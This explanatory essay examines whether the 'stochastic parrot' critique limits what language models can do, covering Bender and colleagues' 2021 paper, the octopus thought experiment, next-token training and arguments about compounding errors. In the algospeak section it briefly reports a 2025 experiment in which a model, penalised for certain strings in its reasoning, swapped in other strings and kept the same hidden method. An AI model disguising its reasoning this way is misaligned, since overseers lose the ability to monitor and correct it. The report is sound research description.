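# Does being a "stochastic parrot" limit what a language model can achieve?

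## What the objection says and how language models are trained

"Stochastic parrot" is a metaphor for a language model, a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text and can generate text by choosing pieces one at a time. "Stochastic" means random according to a probability distribution, and to parrot something is to repeat it without understanding. The phrase comes from a 2021 paper about the risks of ever larger language models. Many people now use it to say that chatbots such as ChatGPT understand nothing. Some also conclude that such systems can never do certain things, such as reason through an unfamiliar problem or discover something new. Whether this conclusion about ability follows depends a good deal on how training works, which the metaphor only partly describes.

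### The 2021 paper and the spread of the phrase

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues asked whether language models can be too big. Emily Bender is a computational linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru co-led Google's team on the ethics of AI. Their co-authors were Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, Gebru's co-lead at Google, who signed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google staff from it. She refused, and her employment there ended in December 2020. Google later dismissed Mitchell. The dispute made the paper famous before most people could read it. Bender's list of press coverage, *Stochastic Parrots*, begins with stories from that December, three months before the authors presented the paper at a conference.

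Most of the fourteen pages of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" concern the resources used in training, the data and the harms. The paper cites an estimate that training one model, including an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. It argues that text scraped from the web overrepresents young people, rich countries and bigoted views, and that datasets of that size can't be documented after they have been collected. As an example of harm, it describes a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after a translation program turned "good morning" into "attack them". Its main advice is to collect only as much data as one can document.

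"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" makes the parrot argument in a few paragraphs. It argues that a language model produces text without communicative intent or any model of the world or the reader, and that readers supply the coherence they think they find. It concludes that the model is "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, without reference to meaning. Form is the observable side of language, such as letters or sounds, as opposed to what it means. The passage builds on earlier work by Bender and Alexander Koller, who used a thought experiment about an octopus to argue that meaning cannot be learned from form alone.

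"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" touches on ability in one sentence of its introduction, which says that language models succeed only in tasks "that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form". The paper doesn't list these tasks. If a model turns out to be good at algebra, a critic can always reply that algebra must have been approachable in that way, so the sentence sets no limit until somebody names the tasks in advance.

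In an interview recorded in October 2024 and published in *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), Bender recalled that she and her co-authors had felt "kind of on thin ice" with this part. In late 2020 hardly anyone used language models to write. They were components of larger systems. A speech recogniser, for instance, would use one to pick the most likely of several transcriptions, and the content came from the person speaking. After ChatGPT came out, people began to ask the models for information. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tweeted that he was a stochastic parrot "and so r u". The American Dialect Society made the phrase its AI-related word of the year for 2023, and by 2025 the paper had more than 8,000 citations. Bender disliked some of this, above all that people had turned a description of a program into an insult for other people.

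Bender also drew conclusions about ability from it. When the interviewers quoted Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, telling students to have a language model clone TikTok, Bender answered that the remark showed he did not understand how the models work and that nobody can instruct one to do that. The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'* reported a lecture that November in which Bender said that correct output "is just by chance" and compared the models to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that answers questions at random. In El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026), Bender said that AI clearly cannot work the way its sellers describe.

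Others have also taken the phrase as a judgment of what the models can do. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) treats it as a popular account of the models' capabilities and limits, and warns that people who rely on it may underestimate the models and so be more exposed to their risks. In *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), the psychologist Zhicheng Lin calls such slogans folk theories, meaning remarks with a definite scope that people later reused as general accounts of what the systems are.

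### Next-token prediction, step by step

Training begins by splitting text into tokens, the units a model works with, which are usually words or parts of words. In *AI and humanity's long conversation*, the mathematician Geordie Williamson (2026) splits the sentence "I've never tickled an echidna!" into ten tokens, including three for "echidna" and one for the exclamation mark. Next-token prediction means giving a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. After "I've never tickled an", the model has to spread a total probability of 1 over its vocabulary, which may hold 50,000 tokens.

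Current models do this with a transformer, a type of neural network. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers, passes the lists through a stack of layers in which each position can use information from earlier positions, and converts the result into probabilities. The network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, determine what the layers do. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that the 2021 paper focused on most, has 175 billion parameters.

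The training text already contains the true next token, so no human needs to mark the answers. The mark is the *loss*: the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. If the model gave it 0.9, the loss is −ln 0.9, about 0.105. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.01 about 4.6. For a text of *n* tokens one takes the average:

loss = −(1/*n*) × Σ ln *p*(token *i* | all tokens before *i*)

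Confident mistakes raise the loss sharply. If a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9 twice and 0.01 once, its average loss is 1.6, nearly all of it from the single bad guess. A model that gives each of 50,000 tokens the same probability has a loss of about 10.8, and a freshly initialised model starts near there. In gradient descent, the training program works out which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, makes those changes, and moves on to the next batch of text. Williamson describes a tiny transformer trained on Shakespeare and prompted with "To be or not". After 200 steps it produced scrambled letters. After 1,000 it continued "To be or nothing are good men", and by 2,400 the output looked like a play at a glance.

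The loss never reaches zero because text is not fully predictable. Many different words could follow "tickle", for example. The lowest possible loss is the entropy of the text, which measures the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect predictor. Researchers have found that the gap between a model's loss and this minimum shrinks along a regular curve as models get more parameters and more data. These scaling laws are a large part of why companies have spent so much on bigger models, but the laws predict only the loss, not which tasks a model with that loss will be able to do.

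Pretraining applies this procedure to a very large body of text, and a model with no further training is called a base model. To generate text, a program draws one token from the base model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Williamson compares a base model to a slightly lossy compression of the internet, as likely to insult or lie as the kind of internet text it is continuing.

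Companies rarely sell base models. In instruction tuning, they continue the training on examples of requests with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they adjust the model towards answers that human raters prefer. In reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, whose results a program can check easily and reliably, the model makes many attempts and the training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Lin stresses that these stages change the same parameters that pretraining set, so they produce a different predictor rather than adding a filter to the old one. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) argues that this makes the parrot metaphor outdated, because it was coined for base models when fine-tuning was in its early stages.

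A program does draw each token at random, but the loss trains the model to give probabilities that depend on the question. A Magic 8 Ball, by contrast, has the same stock of answers for every question. A language model that puts 0.9 on the right answer will give it nine times in ten. Bender is still right that pretraining rewards likely text rather than true text, and these differ wherever people often write things that are false.

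### What "statistical" does and does not describe

The parrot passage fits one kind of language model almost word for word. In 1948 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, built one by hand. He opened a book at random, read until he found a given word, wrote down the word after it, and then repeated the search with that word. One result began "THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER". Later programs did the same with counts of longer sequences, usually up to five words. Such a program is essentially a lookup table. It finds the last few words in a list and reads off what tended to follow them.

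Nobody could extend the table very far. The echidna sentence is ten tokens long, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000 to the power of ten, or about 10^47, contexts of that length. A training text of ten trillion tokens contains at most 10^13 of them. Most of the 10^47 are gibberish that no one will ever type, so the raw number exaggerates the problem, but sensible phrases are missing from the text too. Williamson searched Google for "tickled an echidna" and found no instance of the phrase on the web.

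A language model still gives usable probabilities after a phrase like that. It cannot have looked them up, so it must calculate them, using a function that training fitted to other contexts and that carries over to new ones. This is what generalising means, but it doesn't show how well a model generalises. The old counting programs also generalised, though crudely. When a five-word sequence was missing, they used the last four words, or three. Models also memorise some passages and can reproduce them verbatim. Lin thinks that most output recombines patterns from many sources, and that whether a given text is a copy should be checked case by case.

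People sometimes make the objection sound more exact by calling language models Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the present one. This is formally correct. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) treats every sequence of tokens that fits into the model's context window, the most text it can take in at once, as one state, and each new token as a move to another state. Any model with a fixed vocabulary and a fixed window qualifies, however good or bad it is. So does a chess program that looks only at the board and picks at random from the moves it rates highest. Calling a program a Markov chain describes what its next step depends on but not how it computes that step, and any ability would have to lie in that computation.

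Producing one token at a time also doesn't restrict what a program can compute. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) cites a 2023 proof that next-token predictors can approximate any function that a computer can compute efficiently. The proof covers what the format allows and doesn't show what a model learns from web text.

### The objection as an argument

Set out in steps, the popular objection runs roughly like this:

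1. Training fits a language model to the statistics of text.
2. A system made in that way only recombines pieces of its training text.
3. Task X takes more than recombination.
4. So a language model cannot do X, however large it is or however long its training.

Step 1 is true of base models but incomplete for the products people use, which have had further training and often run inside a larger system that includes search engines and other software. Lin gives the example of GeneGPT, which connects a language model to public genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44.

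The objection depends mostly on step 2, where the word "recombines" can mean two things. In a loose sense, all writing is recombination, since every English sentence rearranges the same 26 letters and every formal proof rearranges a fixed stock of symbols. Step 2 is then true, but step 3 fails for any task whose answer can be written down. In a stricter sense, to recombine is to reuse stretches and local patterns of the training text, as Shannon's method did. Step 3 is then plausible for many tasks, but step 2 becomes a factual claim about what trained models do, and we can't infer it from the training objective. The objection sounds compelling largely because it is easy to accept step 2 in the loose sense and step 3 in the strict one.

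The objection can lead to two different conclusions. A *capability claim* holds that a statistically trained model cannot perform some task, however it is scaled or trained. An *understanding claim* holds that a model lacks meaning or understanding, whatever tasks it performs. Bender's answer about cloning TikTok was a capability claim. Bender and Inie (2026) make an understanding claim in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* when they write that even flawless execution of a task does not make a system intelligent. An understanding claim does not imply a capability claim, since a pocket calculator can multiply without understanding arithmetic.

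A lack of understanding limits what a language model can achieve only if some task can't be performed without understanding. If a model then performs that task, the critic has to give up either the claim that the task requires understanding or the claim that the model lacks it. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) gives up the first. It describes models that "cheat" their way through tests meant to require understanding, and cites experiments in which scores fell once researchers had removed accidental clues from the questions. Those experiments were good evidence about those models and those tests. But since, on the paper's view, a model can pass such a test without understanding, the claim that models lack understanding gives little guidance on which tests a later model will pass.

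*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, further divides the phrase into seven readings. Results could count against some of these but not others.

| Reading | What it asserts | What could count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Markovian | The model holds only frequencies of which symbol follows which | Internal structure that such frequencies cannot account for |
| Optimisation artefact | Apparent competence is brittle pattern-matching | Steady performance on problems unlike the training data |
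| Unreasoning | The internal process is of the wrong kind to be reasoning | Finding the required process inside a model, provided the critic has specified it |
| Frozen | Fixed parameters rule out real updating of beliefs | Correct use of new information, unless only changed parameters count |
| Teleological | The model has no goals | Persistent pursuit of a goal, unless only "genuine" goals count |
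| Social-normative | The model cannot answer for what it says, so it takes no part in giving reasons | No task result |
| Spiritual | The model lacks consciousness, a soul or some other non-computational ingredient | No task result |

The post describes four of these as dead or close to it, beginning with the Markovian one. That wording is too strong for the Markovian one, because language models with a fixed context window are formally Markov chains. The post has grounds to reject only the idea that they are tables of frequencies. A commenter objected that the 2021 paper never held that view, and the text supports the commenter. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" contrasts older counting models, which use only a short stretch of context, with transformers, which use much more.

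The distinctions between these readings are more useful than the verdicts on them. On the optimisation-artefact reading, performance will collapse on unfamiliar problems. This is the plainest prediction any of the readings makes, and the closest to a claim about capability. The unreasoning reading can be tested once someone specifies it in detail, as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has done. He argues that reasoning requires explicit operations on symbols, and he at one point put the chance that current approaches will fail to scale to general intelligence at about 90 percent. The writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) defines a stochastic parrot as a system that produces fluent text without informed intention or accountability, so a model could prove any theorem and still be a parrot. According to the LessWrong post, critics who have lost the argument on one reading can move to another without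 acknowledging it.

The same commenter noticed that the list left out the objection that a model's words lack grounding, the philosophers' term for a connection to things outside language. This objection can be a testable prediction that models will fail wherever the right answer depends on how physical things behave, or a definition under which nothing without senses or a body counts as using language. It seemed to the commenter that sceptics had been moving from the prediction to the definition as the models improved.

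## The view that text alone cannot teach meaning

The best-known version of the grounding objection appeared eight months before the parrot paper. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn what the language means. They were objecting to researchers and journalists who wrote that models such as BERT and GPT-2 "understand" text because they did well on reading tests. Much of the argument concerns what "meaning" should cover, but the paper also predicts what language models would be unable to do, and enough time has passed to check those predictions.

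### Meaning as a link to something outside language

People speak for a purpose, such as to inform someone, ask for something or just be sociable. Bender and Koller call this purpose a communicative intent. They define meaning as a relation *M*, a set of pairs (*e*, *i*) in which *e* is an expression and *i* is an intent it can evoke. Understanding an expression means working out *i* from *e*. When someone says "Open the window!", the intent concerns an actual window, which is outside language.

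A second relation, *C*, pairs each expression with its conventional meaning *s*, the part that stays the same whenever people use it. A listener starts from *s* and works out *i* from the situation and what they know about the speaker. If a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the listener has to guess that this means putting a hand inside one's coat. Conventional meanings also connect language to things outside it, because one must be able to test them for truth against a model of the world.

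A language model's training text contains only the *e* of each pair. Bender and Koller conclude that this gives too little signal to learn either relation, and that adding text doesn't help because each new sentence is just another *e*. English speakers find this hard to notice because they see the meaning of an English sentence along with its letters. The 2020 essay *To Dissect an Octopus* restates the argument and points out that a learner without the language sees only the letters. Such a learner is like a person who knows no Chinese and tries to learn it from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad used that example in 1990 to introduce the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols come to be about anything other than more symbols.

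Bender and Koller also answer the objection that children learn to speak just by listening. In studies they cite, Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it, and toddlers learned a new word from someone attending to the object with them but not from someone speaking behind a screen. These studies are good evidence that children need more than form, but weak evidence about other learners such as language models, which read far more text than any child hears and learn differently.

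### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller illustrate the argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. An octopus, O, taps the cable. O is extremely intelligent and good at statistics, but it knows no English and has never seen the islands. After listening for a long time, it can predict B's replies well. It then cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

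At first A makes small talk, and O probably goes undetected. Such messages are mainly social, so they have to be coherent but don't have to be true of anything.

Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends building instructions and asks what B thinks of it. O does not know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, so it could not build the catapult even with the materials in front of it. But it has noticed that these words appear in the same contexts as "nail" and "mango", and that B often answered such messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that reply. A may well be satisfied, but only because she assumes that B wrote the message and meant something by it.

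Finally, a bear attacks A. She has a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. O can't help, which would expose it, but the bear kills A first. Bender and Koller gave A's question to GPT-2, which produced "You're not going to get away with this!" When they introduced a survival expert in the prompt, it generated advice to punch the bear and run to the store, or to strap the sticks to one's chest. They thought GPT-2 had learned which words go with bears and sticks without learning what any of them meant.

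### From understanding to ability

Bender and Koller use the first two conversations to argue that O can keep up the pretence without understanding. In the bear example, they predict that O will fail. They make the same prediction about any form-only system, which they say "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test" because it cannot connect its utterances to the world.

This step depends on the further premise that nobody can find the right words without knowing what they refer to. But A is asking for a message, and to write a good one, O has to know how words such as "sharpen", "stick" and "bear" go together in accounts of such situations. Bender and Koller think O can't learn enough of this from text, because people constantly have new things to say and O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. That would follow if O could only memorise, but they describe O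 as generalising, by treating words that occur in similar places as partly interchangeable. How far such generalising can go is an open factual question that a definition of meaning can't settle.

O is also handicapped by the narrow range of its text, apart from having only form to learn from. It has read only the conversation of two castaways, who may never have mentioned weapons, whereas a model trained on the web reads survival manuals, hunting stories and physics textbooks. Bender and Koller consider the amount of text irrelevant because O may listen for as long as it likes, but listening longer to A and B is different from reading such varied text.

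Bender and Koller make their plainest prediction in an appendix. They asked GPT-2 five times to continue "Three plus five equals", and it gave seven, six, ten and five, and once no number. They write that the problem is beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", where "LM" covers every system trained only to predict strings. This is a claim about capability, with no condition on model size or the amount of data.

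People often compare the octopus to the Chinese Room, which the philosopher John Searle described in 1980. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese questions by following rulebooks, so well that outsiders take them for a speaker. Searle grants the perfect performance and asks whether anything in the room understands Chinese. His argument, if it works, applies to a system of any ability, so it implies no limit on what machines can do. Bender and Koller cite Searle, but they doubt that a system built from form alone could perform that well.

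Later papers don't always keep the two apart. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) calls them similar in many respects and takes the octopus to be about whether O understands its own messages. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) changes the story so that A and B might never detect O, and says so in a footnote. *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (Guerzhoy, 2024), which is about teaching the debate to students, keeps the original prediction that O will be detected once the questions get complicated. People who cite "the octopus" may therefore be making different claims, only some of which better model performance can refute.

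### What became of the predictions

The arithmetic prediction had failed before Bender and Koller presented it. In May 2020, two months before their conference, OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3. With a few solved examples in the prompt, the largest version got every two-digit addition right and about 80 percent of the three-digit ones. GPT-3 had been trained only by pretraining, so it was a pure language model by their definition. OpenAI's researchers searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, so memorisation is an unlikely explanation. But GPT-3 had not learned addition in general, since its score fell to about 25 percent at four digits and below 10 percent at five.

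The chatbots of 2026 also give sensible advice about bears and can explain how to build a small catapult. These answers are weaker evidence than GPT-3's sums because the chatbots have had training beyond string prediction, and the web text they learned from includes the octopus paper and years of argument about it. Changing the animal and the materials in the questions avoids the second problem but not the first.

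Bender and Koller also imagined training a language model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without a compiler or sample inputs and outputs, and then asking it to execute a program and give its output. They called this test ridiculous and unfair, and said that this was exactly their point, since the code does not include information on how to run it. Models turned out to learn a good deal about running code from text. In a benchmark called CRUXEval, Alex Gu and colleagues (2024) asked models what each of 800 short Python functions would return for a given input. Code Llama 34B, trained by next-token prediction on code and ordinary text, was right 46 percent of the time. GPT-4 reached 81 percent when it wrote out its working first. Code Llama had more to learn from than the thought experiment allows, such as tutorials that print a program next to its result, but all of it was text.

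Translation shows how someone can hold this view despite results like these. Bender and Koller discussed programs that learn to translate from separate texts in two languages, with no translated pairs. If these ever matched programs trained on translations, they wrote, that would seem to contradict their conclusion, or else it would mean that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. In the interview that Bender and colleagues published, Bender takes the second option. She considers machine translation valuable and says that one can test it properly, but describes it as a statistical mapping between languages by a system that understands nothing. Her position is consistent, but it implies that a system can do well without understanding at a task that seems to depend on meaning more than most. One then needs a separate reason to think that giving advice about bears requires understanding.

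### How much of the world text carries

Bender and Koller accept that text contains some trace of meaning. They describe A and B's messages as projections of the senders' intents into words, and they allow that BERT has "probably learned something about meaning", even if incompletely. The disagreement is over how much of that meaning a learner can recover.

In one of their examples, a model learns from English text and unlabelled photos, with nothing to link the two, then must say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reviews findings that bear on this. Text models and vision models both represent what they process as long lists of numbers. Researchers have mapped the lists for words onto the lists for images closely enough to find the right visual concept from the word alone, so the two kinds of model must arrange concepts in similar ways.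 But researchers usually fit such a map using some known pairs of words and images, which the thought experiment rules out. The findings suggest that a text model needs fewer links to the visible world than the example implies, but they don't show that it needs none.

Other critics reject the argument's definition of meaning. The cognitive scientists Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that much of a concept's meaning lies in how it relates to other concepts. This suits terms like "prime number" or "inflation", which nobody learns by looking at an example. On their account, researchers have to examine how a model's internal states relate to each other to find out whether it has meanings, because its training data and objective can't settle the question. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* considers a related proposal,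 on which an internal structure represents part of the world by sharing its pattern, as a map shares the layout of a town. On this analysis, the octopus thought experiment is most convincing to people who assume that only causal or informational contact with things can connect a representation to them.

Bender and Koller had already argued that relations among forms amount to a "deep syntax" and leave out the intents that language exists to convey. Another old objection to structural accounts is that the same pattern can fit several different sets of things, so the pattern alone may not determine what the words refer to. Even then, a model could answer A's question about the bear, because the right reply is the same string of words whichever set of things they refer to.

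*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) argues that if meaning is a relation between language and a reality outside it, then a system that has contact with the world only through language has no access to meaning. This holds even for a translation program that builds a rich internal model of the world from text and uses it to interpret each sentence. Bender and Koller are right under this definition, but their conclusion doesn't rule out such a system being very skilled.

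The Java example drew a more technical reply. Programmers write tests, such as `assert x == 3` after `x = 3`. Most of these assertions hold, so the text itself contains evidence about how the code runs. Bender and Koller accepted this, but said that a developer would first have to equip the learner to recognise and interpret tests. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021), Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues asked whether assertions would be enough even for an ideal learner. Their learner can consult an oracle that always correctly reports whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. The learner must represent each expression so that a second program, which can't consult the oracle, can tell from two representations and the context whether the expressions have the same value.

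This works for *strongly transparent* languages, in which an expression has the same value wherever it validly occurs, as 2+6 does in arithmetic. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, asks the oracle whether each one equals the expression, and stops at the first that does. The search always ends, at the latest when it reaches the expression itself. The learner then stores the position of the matching string. The search stops at the same string for 2+6 and 5+3, so both get the same position, while expressions with different values get different positions. The learner can therefore work out which expressions are equivalent without being told what a number is.

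The method fails when a language has variables, because `x` can be 3 in one program and 7 in the next. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of languages, based on Python, that differ only in a hidden limit *M*, which is either a whole number or infinity. A function in these languages returns whether a number *n* is smaller than *M*. To represent the function for every possible *n*, the learner has to determine *M*. If *M* is infinite, every number the learner tests will be smaller than *M*, and no finite number of tests can rule out a finite limit larger than all the numbers tested. Therefore, no program can learn to represent the function correctly for every language in the family.

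The proof is about representing every language in a family perfectly, and it applies to any program that gets only this kind of answer, whether or not it is a language model. A learner could fall short of that standard and still correctly predict what nearly all ordinary programs do. Merrill and colleagues avoid strong conclusions about natural language, though they expect it to be harder than code, if anything. The positive result matters more as a guide to ability. It gives a precise case in which comparing strings is enough to recover a relation of meaning, so form alone can sometimes provide information about meaning.

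The argument no longer applies to most of the leading models. Bender and Koller say that it does not cover systems whose training data specify relations of meaning, such as pairs of sentences labeled for whether the first implies the second. They thought photos or records of successful interaction could supply grounding, to the extent that speakers' intents show up in them. Companies now train models on captioned pictures, people's ratings of answers and the results of running programs, and the finished products can search the web and operate other software. Critics can still dispute how much grounding this provides, since a caption records little of what its writer intended, but they can't infer from the octopus thought experiment that such a model must fail to learn meaning.

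In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) argue that text-only models cannot discern truth or verify explanations. They point out that a model trained solely on astrology would give astrologically plausible answers. They grant that a model can check its answers when people attach other systems to it, but say this proves their point. It does support their view of what the model is, but a person who wants to know what the whole product can do has little reason to care which component did the checking.

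### Language as something people do together

Some critics think that even describing language as pairs of expressions and intents treats it too much like an object. In *Large Models of What?*, Birhane and McGann (2024) draw on enactive cognitive science, which sees thinking as something living bodies do in dealing with their surroundings. In their view, claims about what language models can do with language assume that a language is a complete and stable thing, and that data can capture everything essential about it. They regard language as an activity, which they call "languaging", and think a collection of texts can't fully capture it.

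Birhane and McGann argue that language models lack three features of human language use. The first is a body, which gives people reasons to speak and a shared world to rely on when words aren't enough. The second is participation. An utterance is unfinished until someone responds to it, and people in ordinary conversation ask for clarification about every 84 seconds. The third is what they call precarity, meaning that people have something to lose when they speak, such as their standing with others, while ChatGPT risks nothing.

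The claim that language models are not linguistic agents in this sense is about understanding, and test scores are not evidence for or against it. Birhane and McGann compare language models to an Airbus, from which they say we learn nothing important about how hummingbirds fly. But an Airbus does fly, and it carries more than a hummingbird can, so the comparison gives no reason to expect a limit on how well language models can perform.

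They also claim that people can't use language models to navigate or understand the real world, because nothing reliably ties the generated text to it. This is much too strong for a system that can look things up or process a photograph, and even a text-only model can pass on correct directions that somebody wrote down. They cite a finding that over 90 percent of 1,008 jokes by ChatGPT were the same 25 jokes, and they note that chatbots seldom ask for clarification. Both were fair criticisms of the chatbots of 2023. Some later products ask the user questions before starting a long task.

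Birhane and McGann's most interesting case is algospeak, the vocabulary that people invent to get past automated moderation, such as "unalive" for "dead" or "accountants" for sex workers. They argue that language models can adopt such words from a prompt but cannot effectively invent them, because models have no urgent need to say anything. They add that if a model could be under that kind of pressure, we would probably have seen signs already. But training can put pressure on a model. In a 2025 experiment, Joey Skaf and colleagues penalised a model for using certain strings in its written reasoning that it relied on to solve the task. The model learned to substitute other strings and kept solving the task by the same method. No community shared the new terms, so this was not algospeak in the full sense, but the model did replace words under pressure without a prompt telling it to, which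 is close to what Birhane and McGann thought unlikely.

### What Bender says now

Bender's recent statements emphasize language models' lack of understanding more than their failures. An interviewer suggested that the models aren't parroting because they produce novel text all the time. According to Bender and colleagues, she replied that the word "stochastic" already allows for output that is not a verbatim copy. As she uses it, the metaphor is about missing meaning, so new sentences are not evidence against it.

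In her February 2026 lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, Bender (2026) summarised the octopus as an intelligent learner that has access only to form and learns only patterns in form. Her summary omits the bear and the prediction that O will fail. She spent more time on how people make meaning together. In one of her examples, a person wondering whether to take an umbrella asks if it is raining, and a friend answers yes. If the person concludes that the friend recommends taking the umbrella, the friend can fairly reply that they didn't say that. The friend is committed to the claim that it is raining, but the listener inferred the advice. Bender gives her conclusion in a slide heading, "The meaning is not in the text".

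Some claims are still about ability. In a press interview, El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA*, she said that the machine remixes text and that there is no mind behind it. She also wanted people to be able to answer "that's not true" when companies say that a machine can do our jobs, be our friend or write literature. The question of friendship resembles the question of understanding, because the answer depends largely on what friendship requires. Whether a machine can do a particular job depends on the job and can't be answered with the octopus or the word "stochastic". Bender gives a better test in her lecture, where she advises people to ask what goes into a system, what comes out, and whether the input holds enough information to produce an accurate output. For example, a photograph of a face doesn't hold enough information to show whether the person is a criminal, and no improvement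 in the model would change that.

Much of what she recommends does not depend on language models being limited in ability. She told El Español that a search engine's AI summary may give a shop's closing time as six o'clock, but she would rather check the shop's own website, because the shop knows its own hours. She thinks it matters even more who wrote a political claim and why. A more accurate model would weaken the practical reason for checking the closing time, but it still would not be a person who can take responsibility for a political opinion. She also wants laws that regulate companies and protect people's privacy, rather than rules for a thinking machine, and those laws would serve the same purpose even if the machine never made a mistake.

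## Technical arguments that next-word prediction has a ceiling

The octopus argument is about what text contains. Other critics accept that a model can learn a great deal from text, but look for a limit in how it produces answers. Three of their arguments are based on specific mechanisms: errors that accumulate over a long text, a fixed amount of computation per token, and a lack of rules that hold for every case. People can test these arguments without first agreeing on what understanding is.

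### Errors that pile up

In the Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), Yann LeCun called autoregressive language models, meaning those that generate text one token at a time, "doomed". LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was then Meta's chief AI scientist. He pictured all possible texts as a tree that branches at every token, with the correct answers forming a much smaller tree inside it. Suppose that each new token has a probability *e* of stepping onto a branch that leads to no correct answer. If these errors are independent, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability

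P(correct) = (1 − *e*)^*n*

If the chance of an error at each token, *e*, is 0.001, a 1,000-token answer is correct 37 percent of the time and a 5,000-token answer 0.7 percent of the time. A better model has a smaller *e*, but the same decline still occurs over longer texts. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the chance of a correct answer halves about every 70 tokens if *e* is 1 percent, and about every 700 if it is 0.1 percent. LeCun concluded that only a major redesign could fix this.

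In an interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), LeCun called the independence of errors "a very strong assumption". The argument doesn't need it. Let *e*ᵢ be the chance of going irreparably wrong at token *i*, given that the text was sound up to then. The chance that the whole text is sound is then exactly (1 − *e*₁)(1 − *e*₂)…(1 − *e*ₙ). As the text gets longer, this product goes to zero if the *e*ᵢ stay above some fixed positive value. It stays above zero only if the *e*ᵢ shrink fast enough for their sum to remain finite. The argument therefore depends on how often a mistake is beyond repair, and whether that happens less often as the text goes on.

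A model that writes out its working can repair many of its mistakes by checking its results and recalculating the wrong ones. If it repairs 99 percent of its errors, *e* falls from 0.001 to 0.00001, and a text of 5,000 tokens has a 95 percent chance of being right. At 500,000 tokens, however, the chance is back to 0.7 percent. Repairing errors at a constant rate allows a text to be a hundred times longer with the same chance of being right, but that chance still falls exponentially with length.

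Miranda suggests comparing LeCun's formula with a model in which the system moves between two states, on track and off track. If it leaves the track with probability *e* per step and returns with probability *r*, it spends *r*/(*r* + *e*) of its time on track in the long run. With *e* = 0.001 and *r* = 0.01, that is 91 percent, however long the text is. The two-state model suits work that people judge by its final state, such as a program that must pass its tests, but not a list of moves in which every entry must be correct. Miranda proposes fitting both formulas to systems that have a strict checker, such as the proof-checking program Lean, but reports no results.

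Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that most tokens carry hardly any risk of error. They cite a measurement that only about 9 percent of the tokens in ordinary text depend on distant context. If a text of 5,000 tokens has 450 of these key tokens, each with an error rate of 0.001, and the rest are safe, the chance of an error-free text is 64 percent. But this example also lowers the expected number of errors to 0.45, from the 5 expected if every token had that error rate. If the text still has five errors on average and all of them fall on key tokens, the chance is about 0.7 percent, the same as when the errors are spread evenly. Concentrating the errors helps only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues assume that it does, but if the share stayed at 9 percent, the chance of success would still fall exponentially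 with length.

Arbuzov and colleagues make a stronger case that errors cluster. Once a model commits to something wrong, it often makes several more errors as a result, so the same number of errors can spoil fewer texts. If those five errors always came together, 37 percent of the texts would have none. Errors also tend to differ between attempts at the same problem, so it helps to take several answers and choose the most common one. Arbuzov and colleagues cite an experiment in which this raised a model's score on school mathematics problems by 17.9 points. It doesn't help when the model lacks a fact, since every attempt then goes wrong in the same way.

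Dependence between errors can also make accuracy fall more steeply than it does under LeCun's formula. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) gave models repetitive tasks with only one correct output. The error rate per step grew with the length of the sequence, which can make accuracy drop suddenly.

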